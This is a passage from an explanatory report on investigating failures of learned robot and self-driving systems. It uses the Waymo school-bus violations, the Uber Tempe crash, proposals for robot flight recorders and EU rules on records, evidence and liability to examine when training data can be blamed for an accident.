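The best-documented violation happened on 12 January 2026, two months after the update. The NTSB described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before eight on a clear morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus in the lane next to it.

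The Waymo car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance. Another car went past. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same.

The assistant's wrong answer may be only part of the explanation. The NTSB has not reported what the assistant could see. If the picture was late, or too small to show the lights clearly, the equipment was partly at fault. The reason the car sent the question is also unknown. Its software may have had low confidence in its reading of signals that were in plain view, or Waymo may have designed the car to send a question whenever it stops for a school bus. The design also seems to have let the car proceed after a single "No", even though the stop arms were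 still out.

The November update could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented this, because a rule that makes the car wait while the signals are active has no effect once the software treats them as inactive.

### Who could confirm each cause

More than one of these causes may have contributed to the same violation, and different violations may have different causes. Each can be tested, though mostly with evidence that Waymo holds:

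| Suspected cause | What would confirm it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing training data | Adding the missing kind of recording and retraining prevents the violation, while adding the same amount of other data does not | Waymo has the training data and the means to retrain |
| Perception error | The car's log shows no active signals at a moment when its own cameras had a clear view of them | Waymo has the logs; the district's bus cameras can show whether the signals were on |
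| Planning rule | The log shows that the software recognised the signals and drove on anyway; with the rule removed, a replay of the scene ends with the car waiting | Waymo has the logs and the software |
| Human error | The assistant's screen clearly showed the active signals, and in a replay with the answer "Yes" the car waits | Waymo has the recording of the session and the software |

Engineers could find out whether the assistant's answer caused the car to pass the bus on 12 January by changing only that answer. They could also withhold the answer to see whether the car would eventually have driven on by itself. If the car still passes the bus when they tell the planner directly that the signals are active, neither better perception nor a better assistant would have been enough to prevent it.

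NHTSA asked for much of this evidence in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December with a deadline of 20 January. It requested video of each incident and of any remote assistance, the car's planned paths, and the movements the car had predicted for other road users. It also asked how Waymo detects stopped school buses and what design changes the company had made since March 2020, and it requested a short explanation of each decision that led to a possible violation.

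None of the letter's twelve numbered requests mentions training data, although its definition of the system includes "data". With full answers, NHTSA could probably recognise a perception error or a bad planning rule, but it could not confirm that missing data caused either one unless Waymo had run the retraining experiment and handed over the results. A recording device in the car would not fill this gap, because it would store what the car observed and did but not the examples the software learned from.

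The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by September 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

In an earlier crash, on 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The cause was a design failure, but people could easily mistake it for a lack of data and assume that the software had been trained on pedestrians and cyclists but on too few people pushing bicycles.

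The NTSB, which lists the crash in *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, reached a different conclusion in its 2019 final report. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it repeatedly failed to recognise that she was crossing the road. When it did recognise the danger, a one-second delay, which Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms, used up most of the remaining time.

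More recordings of people with bicycles might have helped a little by making the software's classification of her steadier. The software would then have kept her earlier positions and might have predicted her path. But it would still have ignored earlier positions after any other change of classification and delayed the braking, because Uber's engineers had chosen to make it work that way. Those choices did not come from the training data.

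The NTSB also found causes outside the software. It concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks was one of the contributing factors. An engineer with access only to the training set would have missed both.

The Tempe investigators could reject the simple explanation that blamed the training data because they had a record of how the software classified Herzberg from moment to moment. The corresponding records for Austin are not public, so it is too early to attribute the failures there either to a shortage of school buses in the training data or to the kind of fault found in Tempe.

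### Four hours in a parking lot

Hafezizadeh described the December session as a way of testing the software further. If Waymo also trained on the recordings, two cars recording for four hours would have produced eight hours of data. The fleet drove two million miles each week, or 100,000 hours at an average of 20 miles an hour, so the cars had probably met many more school buses in ordinary traffic than in the parking lot. They had also recorded their own violations, and those recordings are more relevant than a staged stop because they show the conditions under which the software failed.

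Data collected in a parking lot lacks much of what was present on East Oltorf Street, where the bus stood on the far side of a five-lane road and other drivers were passing it. Using seven makes of bus varies the paint and the position of the lights, but it doesn't help with oncoming traffic unless someone stages that too. New data can even create a shortcut. If most of the clear examples of waiting come from one parking lot, a network may learn to wait in parking lots, much as the arm trained by Xing and colleagues learned to connect a camera angle with a bag. A safer collection would show the same bus in the same place with its signals on and off, and repeat this on many streets.

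Recordings of ordinary traffic carry a different risk. Austin's bus cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers. A policy trained to copy surrounding traffic would also learn from those drivers, and on the morning of 12 January a single stop would have given it five bad examples. More recordings of this traffic would not correct the habit, but removing the illegal passes or giving them less weight might.

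Even well-chosen recordings can only change the parts of the system that learn from them. They may teach the car to recognise a stop arm from farther away, but they can't change what the assistant in Michigan sees on the screen. If engineers wrote the rule about priority vehicles by hand, the recordings won't change it either.

### Testing the repair

Waymo could begin by replaying every known violation with the old and the new software. The old version should pass the bus again, since otherwise the replay isn't reproducing the fault. If the new version waits, the engineers can undo the changes one at a time to find which ones make the car wait. Replays have a weakness, because the recorded traffic doesn't react when the car behaves differently. In the replay, a driver who followed the Waymo car past the bus in January would drive into the stationary car.

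In simulation and on closed roads, the testers could change the direction of approach and the number of lanes, partly hide the stop arm behind a lorry, let other cars go past, or have the assistant answer late or wrongly. They should keep some streets and makes of bus out of development, so that the engineers can't tune the software to the test. To prevent a car that never moves near a bus from passing, the test must also require cars to drive on once the bus has switched off its lights and folded its arm, and to make way for an ambulance.

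To test whether missing data was the cause, Waymo would have to train two versions with the same code and rules, one with the added bus recordings and one with an equal amount of other driving. It would have to train each version several times. If both versions stop equally well, the bus recordings did not repair the behaviour.

Waymo's performance on the road should be judged by the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Its 24 violations in Austin would be a rate of 1 per cent if its cars had met 2,400 stopped buses, but 0.01 per cent if they had met 240,000. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters. Without it, nobody outside the company can check Waymo's claim that its cars do better than human drivers.

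A short test without failures proves little. If a car stops correctly in n independent encounters, one can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A hundred correct stops in a parking lot would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3 per cent. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the cars would need to stop correctly in about 3,000 encounters without a failure, on streets like those where they will drive.

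Waymo stated in November 2026 that it had received no citations for passing school buses since March. If this is correct, it is good evidence of improvement in Austin, because the period includes roughly twenty school weeks, in which the district would have recorded about 30 violations at the earlier rate. However, violations don't always lead to citations. The first incident that Waymo attributed to the August software drew no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring.

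The company credits "significant improvements" in how its cars behave around school buses, but any of several changes could have produced the result. Even the November 2025 release combined the main correction with other enhancements for stopped school buses. Waymo could test how much new recordings contributed by retraining the current software without them and checking in simulation whether the cars start passing stopped buses again.

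## A flight recorder for robots

Investigators of the Tempe crash could follow the software's changing classification of Elaine Herzberg because the test car had recorded it. Many robots keep no comparable record. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant parts of the robot's internal state. They call it an *ethical black box* because they think it would be unethical to deploy a robot without one, not because the box makes ethical judgements.

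Such a recorder covers only what happens while the robot is in use. Any flaws from training are already in a learned policy by then, so an investigator also needs records the developer made before deployment.

### What the box stores

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a draft open standard for the device in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, and another tracks what is in the memory. The rest hold time-stamped data from the robot, which can include the commanded and actual positions of its motors, sensor readings, camera frames, sound clips, users' commands and the robot's replies. Another field records decisions, each with a numerical code and an optional reason such as "obstacle detected".

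The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every 2 seconds, camera frames at most once every 10 seconds, and commands whenever they occur. Once the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

These rates are slow for a robot arm. The recoveries from failed grasps that researchers found in DROID lasted a median of 1.1 seconds. A box that takes a reading every 2 seconds would catch an event of that length 55 per cent of the time, and one that takes a camera frame every 10 seconds would catch it 11 per cent of the time. Manufacturers can record faster, but the draft doesn't require it.

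The draft also does not limit who may read the log. An earlier framework, *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), envisages a team of independent experts, a senior manager from the place where the accident happened and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The framework is modelled on aviation, where information from major investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish people or support legal claims.

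### A staged accident in a warehouse

The researchers built and tested early versions of the box on two small robots, the e-puck and MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). They also planned to stage accidents with "social robots", meaning any robots that work close to people. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) describe one of these staged accidents in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*.

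In February 2024, volunteers in Bristol acted out a story about two warehouse workers. Paul, who wears a powered exoskeleton to lift boxes, gets into a scuffle with Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then keeps working without a supervisor, and a colleague later finds him unconscious beneath a shelf. Two investigators who had not seen the performance inspected the scene, interviewed the participants and read the log. The recorder saved 12 values every second, covering muscle signals, the commands to the elbow motors, and each elbow's position, torque and temperature.

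In Paul's accident, all the logged values went to zero when he fell. The investigators concluded from this that the exoskeleton had lost power, which was the cause the organisers had planned. Winfield and colleagues call this evidence unambiguous, but they also report a suggestion that the box should store a regular "heartbeat", because a row of zeros could mean that the recorder had failed. Paul's statement that the suit had stopped responding made a power failure the more likely explanation.

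The investigators were less sure about the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike. However, a fault had kept the muscle signals out of the log, and a quick shove could have happened between readings, which were a second apart.

Afterwards, the investigators thought they should have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions. They also warned that a log can be persuasive but misleading because it records only part of what happened. The staged fault was in the power supply, so the exercise provides no evidence about how well the box would help with a bad decision by a learned policy.

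### Questions put to the log

The Bristol investigators found the data hard to interpret and wanted software to display them. *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering* (Kunze, Gunes and colleagues, 2022) proposes letting investigators question the log in ordinary language. In its invented example, a robot arm has injured someone. An investigator asks, "Did you notice any anomalous forces on the arm?" and the system answers, "Anomalous forces were detected at 10:34am."

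To produce such an answer, the system stores the robot's knowledge and logged events as a *knowledge graph*, a network of facts such as who was where and when. It finds the part of the graph that best matches the question, processes it with a neural network, and passes the result to a language model that writes the answer. Kunze and colleagues report no test of the whole system, and they acknowledge that the language model may reason incorrectly even from correct facts.

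*Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra et al., 2024) describes a similar system, tested on a mobile robot in a simulated hospital. The software condenses the raw log into short notes about events such as an obstacle or a change of route, and a language model uses those notes to answer questions.

They also made the log harder to falsify. A *hash* is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. Their program links the hashes in a chain,

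hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ),

where mᵢ is a message from the robot and ‖ means that the program joins the two before hashing them. Altering one message changes every later hash. The program stores the hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite, while the messages themselves stay elsewhere.

The protection covers only the messages that enter the chain. In one tested setting, the program hashed one in 50 camera images, or about one every 2 seconds, so someone could alter the 49 in between without breaking the chain.

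### Where the log stops

Suppose the arm that took the dictionary instead of the atlas had carried a perfect recorder. The log would contain the instruction, the camera images and the motor commands, so an investigator could rule out a mistyped instruction, a blocked camera or a faulty motor. But several training histories could have produced the same log. The atlas may have stood at the left end of the shelf in every demonstration, someone may have attached the wrong instruction to a batch of recordings, or a technician may have loaded an old version of the policy. Each would need a different repair, and the investigator couldn't tell which from the log, because it doesn't include the demonstrations, labels, order of training or policy version.

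The field for decisions doesn't solve this. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that if the box records the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning, an investigator can discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a robot with explicit rules, because each state corresponds to a written rule. A neural policy that maps images to movements may never represent a reason like "obstacle detected" in a form the box could store. Even a complete record of the network's activity would not show why training produced its weights.

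The 2020 framework uses *why-because analysis*, in which investigators test each suspected cause by asking whether the accident would have happened without it. In its example, a care robot fails to raise the alarm after an elderly woman falls, partly because it has lost its connection to the smart home's hub. Engineers could test that cause by restoring the connection and staging another fall, but they would have to retrain the policy to test whether the atlas's position in the demonstrations was a cause.

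The investigator still needs the log for that test, because the retrained policy has to be given the same observation that preceded the error. A camera frame from eight seconds earlier may show a different scene. For a diffusion policy, the recorder should also store the random noise from which the policy generated the movement, since different noise might produce a different movement.

### Records for each kind of explanation

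| Explanation | Records the developer would have to keep |
|---|---|
| Origin | Who made each recording, when, where and on which robot; the instructions to the collectors; who labelled it and any later corrections; any edits to the finished policy |
| Similarity | The images and actions as the network received them; the policy version in use, including its image encoder; the code that crops and scales the images |
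| Influence | The exact dataset version and the weight of each part; the starting model; the training code and settings; the order of the examples; the random seed; checkpoints |
| Dataset | The whole collection, with searchable labels for objects, positions, backgrounds and cameras; a list of what the developer removed and why |

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the network's parameters at one point in training. The *random seed* is the number that sets the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. An engineer needs the seed to reproduce this particular policy, and even then small differences in hardware or software can change the result. To find out whether certain demonstrations usually cause an error, the engineer should instead train with several seeds. For reinforcement learning, the developer also has to store the agent's experience in the order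 it occurred, as Irfan and colleagues did for their simulated car.

The robot's log must identify the policy that was running, or all these records may lead to the wrong policy. Outsiders faced this problem in Austin while Waymo was installing its update. The draft standard has an optional field for the robot's version but none for its policy. A manufacturer could put a 32-byte hash of the policy's parameters in one of the fields the draft leaves free.

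The training records themselves are much larger. Suppose a developer adapts a model the size of π0, with 3.3 billion parameters, to a new task using 1,000 demonstrations:

| Record | Assumptions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 30 seconds each, two cameras, 10 images a second, 307,200 bytes per image | 184 GB |
| Checkpoints | Ten, with 12 bytes per parameter so that training can resume from any of them | 396 GB |
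| Order of the examples | 30,000 steps, 32 examples per step, 8 bytes per example | 0.008 GB |
| Labels, instructions, code and settings | A generous allowance | 1 GB |
| Total | | 581 GB |

The image size comes from an example in the draft standard. The message rates and sizes that Fernández-Becerra and colleagues report add up to about 27.6 megabytes a second, nearly all uncompressed camera images. At that rate, their robot would fill 581 gigabytes in under six hours. The developer also needs only one set of training records for each version of the policy, however many robots use it.

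The estimate leaves out the data used to train the starting model. If π0's ten million or so earlier demonstrations were the same size as these, they would take up about 1,800 terabytes. Compression could greatly reduce that, but the developer would have to keep the same compressed images that the network learned from.

### What IEEE 7001 requires

IEEE, a professional body that issues technical standards, has a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001-2021. IEEE (2021) describes its purpose as setting measurable, testable levels of transparency. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, investigators need to trace the internal processes that may have led to an accident. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, summarise the levels for robots in the draft:

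| Level | Requirement on behalf of accident investigators |
|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot and can play it back |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A log that follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

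None of these levels mentions training data. The drafters mention it for safety certifiers, who at higher levels may need details of the contents and sources of a learning system's training data. Lawyers and expert witnesses may use the certifiers' information. An investigator might therefore get it indirectly, but the investigators' levels do not reach the model depth that Sheh and Monteath require for forensic use.

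Level 4 is also hard to meet honestly with a learned policy. In one of the drafters' examples, a company chooses level 3 for a cleaning robot, partly because the robot will not learn. This implies that a robot that learns might need level 4. But a neural policy may have no stated reasons to log. If the manufacturer adds a separate program that writes plausible reasons, the log will contain rationalisations of the robot's decisions.

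A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for any one group of people, and a manual is enough to reach that level for users. The drafters therefore want manufacturers to report the level for each group instead of only claiming compliance.

### Datasheets

Dataset documentation can supply some of what the log lacks. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets for datasets*, in which a dataset's creators answer a fixed set of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and who will maintain it. A datasheet for the books would be a good place to record the collectors' instructions, and answering a question about known gaps might have led someone to notice that the atlas never moved.

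The robot dataset format that Capuano and colleagues describe covers some of this, but apparently not the operator's instructions. A full datasheet would help most with origin and dataset explanations. It cannot replace the recordings, because the people who write it can report only the patterns they noticed.

Pooled collections need a further document, because combining datasets may create a misleading link like the one Xing and colleagues studied. Accurate datasheets for the individual datasets would not reveal the link unless someone compared them, so whoever pools the data should record the proportions and check which tasks appear with which cameras.

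### Privacy, secrecy, cost and bought data

A robot that records its surroundings in a home also records the people who live there, and demonstrations may show operators and passers-by. Overwriting old records limits how much the recorder stores. Kunze and colleagues suggest letting each questioner see only the parts of the knowledge graph suitable for them. Storing hashes on the blockchain instead of messages also keeps the images out of public view. Training data are harder to protect in these ways, because an investigator may need the images that show someone's face or kitchen. If a developer deletes a person's recordings after training, it should at least note which ones, so nobody mistakes the remaining data for the complete set.

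Manufacturers may object that their data and training methods are trade secrets. They could instead give investigators confidential access, or run retraining experiments that the investigators specify and supervise. They could also publish a hash of the training records when they release a policy. After an accident, an investigator could then check that the manufacturer had not altered the records since the release, without competitors seeing them. The hash would not show that the original records were accurate.

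The recorder itself can be inexpensive. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a prototype that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, low-cost computer, and stores its data on a memory card. The prototype saves space by ignoring insignificant changes in a signal. A company that can train such a model can also afford to store the training records for the 1,000 demonstrations. Retraining a large policy several times costs far more, but a developer would need to do so only when an accident justified the expense.

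Data bought from others are the hardest case, because a developer cannot keep records it never received. The developer can still record the supplier's name and the version and hash of the starting model, and can make access to the supplier's data after an accident a condition of the purchase. Without that access, an influence explanation can cover only the developer's own data. This would not have been enough to explain why the two versions of SmolVLA that Gerigk and colleagues compared behaved differently.

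## European rules on records, evidence and liability

A robot maker can make access to a supplier's data a condition of buying its model, but a person injured by the robot has no contract with either company. The law determines what that person can find out and from whom they can claim. The three most relevant European Union laws cover machine safety, artificial intelligence and defective products. An invented accident shows how they apply together.

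### A broken forearm

Alder, a software company, trains a large policy on recordings from 40 laboratories and sells it to Birch. Birch fine-tunes the policy on 1,000 of its own demonstrations, installs it in a robot arm that stacks crates, and sells the arm under the Birch name. Cedar buys one for its warehouse in March 2027. In June, a worker leans in to straighten a crate. The arm swings past at full speed and breaks her forearm.

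Two safeguards should have protected her. Birch meant the policy to slow the arm near people, and a separate camera system, with its own trained network, stops the arm when it detects someone within reach. But Cedar had shrunk the area the camera system watches, because the arm kept stopping.

The policy may have learned its full-speed swing from the data. Some of the 40 laboratories had filmed researchers beside small arms that nobody slowed down because they were too weak to hurt anyone. Some of Birch's own operators had steered the large arm past colleagues at full speed because they were in a hurry. We call these recordings *fast passes*.

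### What the arm has to record

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and therefore covers Birch's arm. Machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and work with some autonomy must record data about their safety-related decisions and keep the data for one year. This duty covers only software that performs a safety function, which means carrying out a protective measure against some risk.

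Both conditions are open to dispute. The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so Birch could argue that the term excludes its networks because they stopped learning before the sale. An authority could reply that the rule would then apply to almost nothing, since few manufacturers would let a safety system keep learning in use.

The camera system has a safety function, since its only job is to stop the arm. The policy's job is to stack crates. Whether its slowing near people counts as a protective measure may depend on whether Birch treated it as one in its risk assessment. If Birch did not, the record could show what the camera system detected in June but contain nothing about why the arm swung at full speed.

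The regulation covers Cedar's part in the accident better. The machine has to collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, which should include the shrinking of the watched area. It must also be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and a log of interventions and new versions of safety software has to remain available for five years after each upload.

The regulation requires the decision records and the version log "exclusively" so that the manufacturer can demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks, and it gives workers no right to see them.

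Birch also has to write technical documentation before it sells the arm, and keep the documentation for at least ten years. For an autonomous machine whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data, this includes, "where appropriate", a description of the system's capabilities and limitations and of the data, development and testing behind it. Birch might comply by writing "a licensed policy, fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations by trained operators", and then delete the demonstrations. An authority may ask for the safety software's source code, but the regulation defines source code as text in a programming language that humans can understand. A network's weights do not fit that definition.

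An independent body must assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions before they are sold, according to a European Parliament summary. That body would see Birch's description of the data, but not necessarily the data itself.

The regulation requires an autonomous machine, where relevant, to communicate to its operators "what it is going to do and why". A display that read "Moving to the left pallet because the right one is full" would probably be enough. This attribute explanation of a planned movement would not help anyone find out in June why the arm had failed to slow down.

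### How the AI Act came to miss the arm

The AI Act of 2024 goes further on training data. Its main duties concern *high-risk* AI systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for listed uses such as choosing job applicants. Under Article 10, the developer of such a system must have procedures that cover where the training data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and which gaps might matter. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 11 and Annex IV require the developer to document the datasets, including their origin and selection. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its life.

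Like a datasheet, this documentation cannot replace the recordings, but the Act also lets national authorities demand access to training datasets when their work requires it.

Almost none of this applies directly to Birch's arm. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints the Act with the changes marked. One change moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. For high-risk systems in Section B products, little of the Act applies beyond the rule that classifies them as high-risk, a new article on testing in real conditions, and the final provisions. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with accidents at work, also concludes that the Act's technical obligations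 for high-risk AI no longer apply to machinery.

The duties are due to return through the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus obliges the European Commission to add requirements to that regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on data, documentation, logs, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the Act's high-risk rules begin for AI in other regulated products. For the listed uses, the high-risk rules begin on 2 December 2027. Birch sold the arm in 2027, before any of these rules take effect.

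For a robot arm sold in late 2028, Birch might have to document the data behind the stacking policy as well as the camera system. Under the amended Act, software that only automates a task does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A stacking policy whose failure could break someone's arm seems to fall under that exception.

But the list of rules that the Commission must carry over omits Article 25 of the AI Act, which matters for pretrained policies. That article requires the developer of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the developer needs. Without it, Birch could have a duty to document its training data while Alder had no duty to tell Birch what the 40 laboratories recorded. Birch would have to negotiate for that information before buying the policy.

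Article 86, the right to an explanation, is not on the list either. It applies when an organisation uses a listed high-risk system to reach a decision that significantly affects someone, who can then ask for the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It would not have helped the worker much, because a swing of the arm is not such a decision. If Cedar used an AI system to assign tasks based on workers' past behaviour, she might be entitled to learn why it had sent her to that station. Even then, Cedar could probably answer without mentioning any training data.

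### Whom the worker can sue

She would seek compensation under the Product Liability Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Each member state must pass its own law to implement it, and many were late. Only Hungary had done so by June 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by early December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Member states can depart from the directive's text in only a few ways, so the text is still a reasonable guide to her claim.

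Liability under the directive is strict. As Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains, the worker has to prove that the arm was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was at fault.

Her clearest claim is against Birch, which made the arm and sold it under its own name. She can also sue Alder as the manufacturer of a component, because the directive treats software as a product and a component can be intangible. If a university had instead released the policy as free software outside any commercial activity, the directive would not apply to the university, but Birch could still be liable for building the policy into its arm.

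The 40 laboratories are probably not liable under the directive. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), information such as media content is not a product under the directive, and a collection of recordings looks more like information than software. The recordings are also not built into the arm, which contains only weights fitted to them in training.

Cedar is not on the directive's list either, because it only used the arm. This is odd, given that Cedar shrank the area the camera system watched. The worker's rights against her employer depend on national law, including any accident insurance scheme.

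### Getting hold of the evidence

Suppose she sues Birch and Alder. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order them to disclose relevant evidence that they have. For an arm sold in 2027, this is what the Machinery Regulation obliges anyone to store:

| Evidence | Who probably has it | Required storage |
|---|---|---|
| The camera system's decisions | Birch or Cedar | One year, if the system is "self-evolving" |
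| Interventions and new versions of safety software | Birch or Cedar | Five years after each upload |
| Description of the data and testing | Birch | Ten years |
| Birch's 1,000 demonstrations | Birch | No express duty |
| The laboratories' recordings | Alder and the laboratories | No express duty |

The court has to limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. An order for all of Alder's data would probably fail that test, but an order for every recording in which a person stands within reach of a moving arm, together with Birch's instructions to its operators, has a better chance of passing. The court can also require a party to present evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the evidence is thousands of video files.

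If Birch refuses, the court presumes that the arm was defective, and Birch has to prove otherwise. But the duty covers only evidence at Birch's disposal. The worker has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company liable for it. If she sues after 18 months, Birch may already have deleted the decision records, as the Machinery Regulation allows, and she might get neither the records nor the presumption. Her lawyer should promptly ask Birch to preserve the records.

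Only Cedar has the record of the changed setting. The directive's disclosure rules bind the parties to the case, and Cedar isn't one, so she would need some other power under national law to obtain the record.

The directive also doesn't clearly oblige Birch to run new experiments, such as retraining the policy without the suspect recordings. A German draft law would go somewhat further. According to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, a court could order a defendant to create documents by compiling or classifying information under its control. Such an order might cover a list of all the fast passes, but retraining a network is more than compiling. A court-appointed expert might do the retraining instead, if Alder and Birch handed over the data and someone paid for the computing.

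### Winning without the training data

The worker may not need any of this, because a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. She can try to show that an arm that swings past a person at full speed fails that standard, whatever the cause.

The court presumes a defect if the injured person shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use, or that the robot arm broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. A missing decision log would probably not count as such a breach, since the log serves to prove compliance and doesn't itself protect anyone. A control system that lets an error in its logic endanger people would be more likely to count.

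Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that kind of defect, as a broken forearm is when a robot arm does not slow down. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect and its link to the injury are likely. Birch can rebut all of these presumptions.

They concern the link between the defect and the injury. She does not have to prove that the fast passes caused the defect, and proving that alone would not win the case. Suppose an expert retrains the policy without fast passes, and the arm then slows down every time. This would show that a better arm was possible, but under the Product Liability Directive a product is not defective merely because someone later sells a better one. She would still have to argue that people were entitled to expect the better behaviour in 2027.

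The training data matter more to the companies' defences. Birch can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the arm was on sale or under Birch's control. Birch's own ignorance is no excuse. Here the defence looks weak, because anyone who watched the recordings could see arms rushing past people. It would be stronger for a correlation that no one had thought to look for, though the published work on shortcuts makes that harder to claim each year.

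Birch also cannot argue that the arm was safe when sold and became dangerous through a later software update, as long as Birch controlled the update. A company that keeps releasing retrained versions of its policy therefore remains responsible for what each version has learned.

Alder can avoid liability by proving that the defect is due to the design of Birch's arm or to Birch's instructions. Its data would be good evidence for this, because the laboratories' fast passes were harmless on the small arms that made them. Alder could say that the passes became dangerous only when Birch put the policy into an arm strong enough to break a bone. Birch would answer that Alder knew its customers built large arms but never mentioned the fast passes.

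### From data to responsibility

It is tempting to skip the legal detail and reason directly from the data:

1. The arm's movement caused the injury.
2. The movement depended on certain recordings.
3. An identifiable party chose those recordings or should have checked them.
4. Therefore, that party is answerable for the injury.

The first premise is true here, but the movement was only one cause. If Cedar had not changed the camera system's settings, the arm would probably have stopped. Even an accurate explanation by training data would not include that change.

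In one sense, the second premise is too easy to satisfy. Without the many recordings of people lifting crates, the arm could not have moved a crate and would not have hit anyone. The injury therefore depended on those recordings too, but nobody would hold the people who made them responsible. The useful question is why the arm passed at full speed *instead of slowing down*, and the lifting recordings make no difference to that.

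In another sense, the premise is hard to satisfy. Estimates of the influence of single recordings are noisy, so suppose engineers remove each firm's fast passes as a group, retrain the policy several times, and test it with a dummy in the worker's place. These results are invented:

| Training data | Trials in which the arm passes at full speed |
|---|---|
| Everything | 60% |
| Without Alder's fast passes | 50% |
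| Without Birch's fast passes | 45% |
| Without either | 5% |

Alder can point out that without its fast passes the rate would still have been 50 per cent, so the accident might well have happened anyway. Birch can make nearly the same argument. Yet the rate falls to 5 per cent when both groups are removed. If a court considers only whether the harm would have occurred without one party's contribution, it could clear both firms, although together they account for nearly all of the danger. Legal systems commonly make an exception when several causes would each have been enough, and the same exception should apply to arguments from data.

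In the third premise, "chose" and "should have checked" apply to different people. The laboratories chose to film their small arms. Alder chose to pool the films, and Birch chose Alder's policy and the strength of the arm. No one chose the combination itself. Whether someone should have checked it depends on how hard the check would have been. Software that finds people in images is widely available, so Alder could have listed every recording of a person near a moving arm for much less than it cost to train the policy. Birch had only 1,000 demonstrations and could have watched them all in a day or so. A laboratory that had shared its films for research could not reasonably have been expected to do either check.

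Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an injury can depend on a party's data without that party being at fault. A researcher who stood next to a harmless arm in 2022 may have contributed to the injury in the same way as Birch's hurried operator, but did nothing wrong. The argument also needs the premise that the party took less care over the data than it should have, and that proper care would have guarded against this kind of injury. It then resembles an ordinary negligence claim.

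Such claims remain largely a matter of national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Some countries are making their own rules. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by AI systems disclosure of evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against liability insurers. If Cedar's warehouse were in Italy, the worker might have more than one route to compensation.

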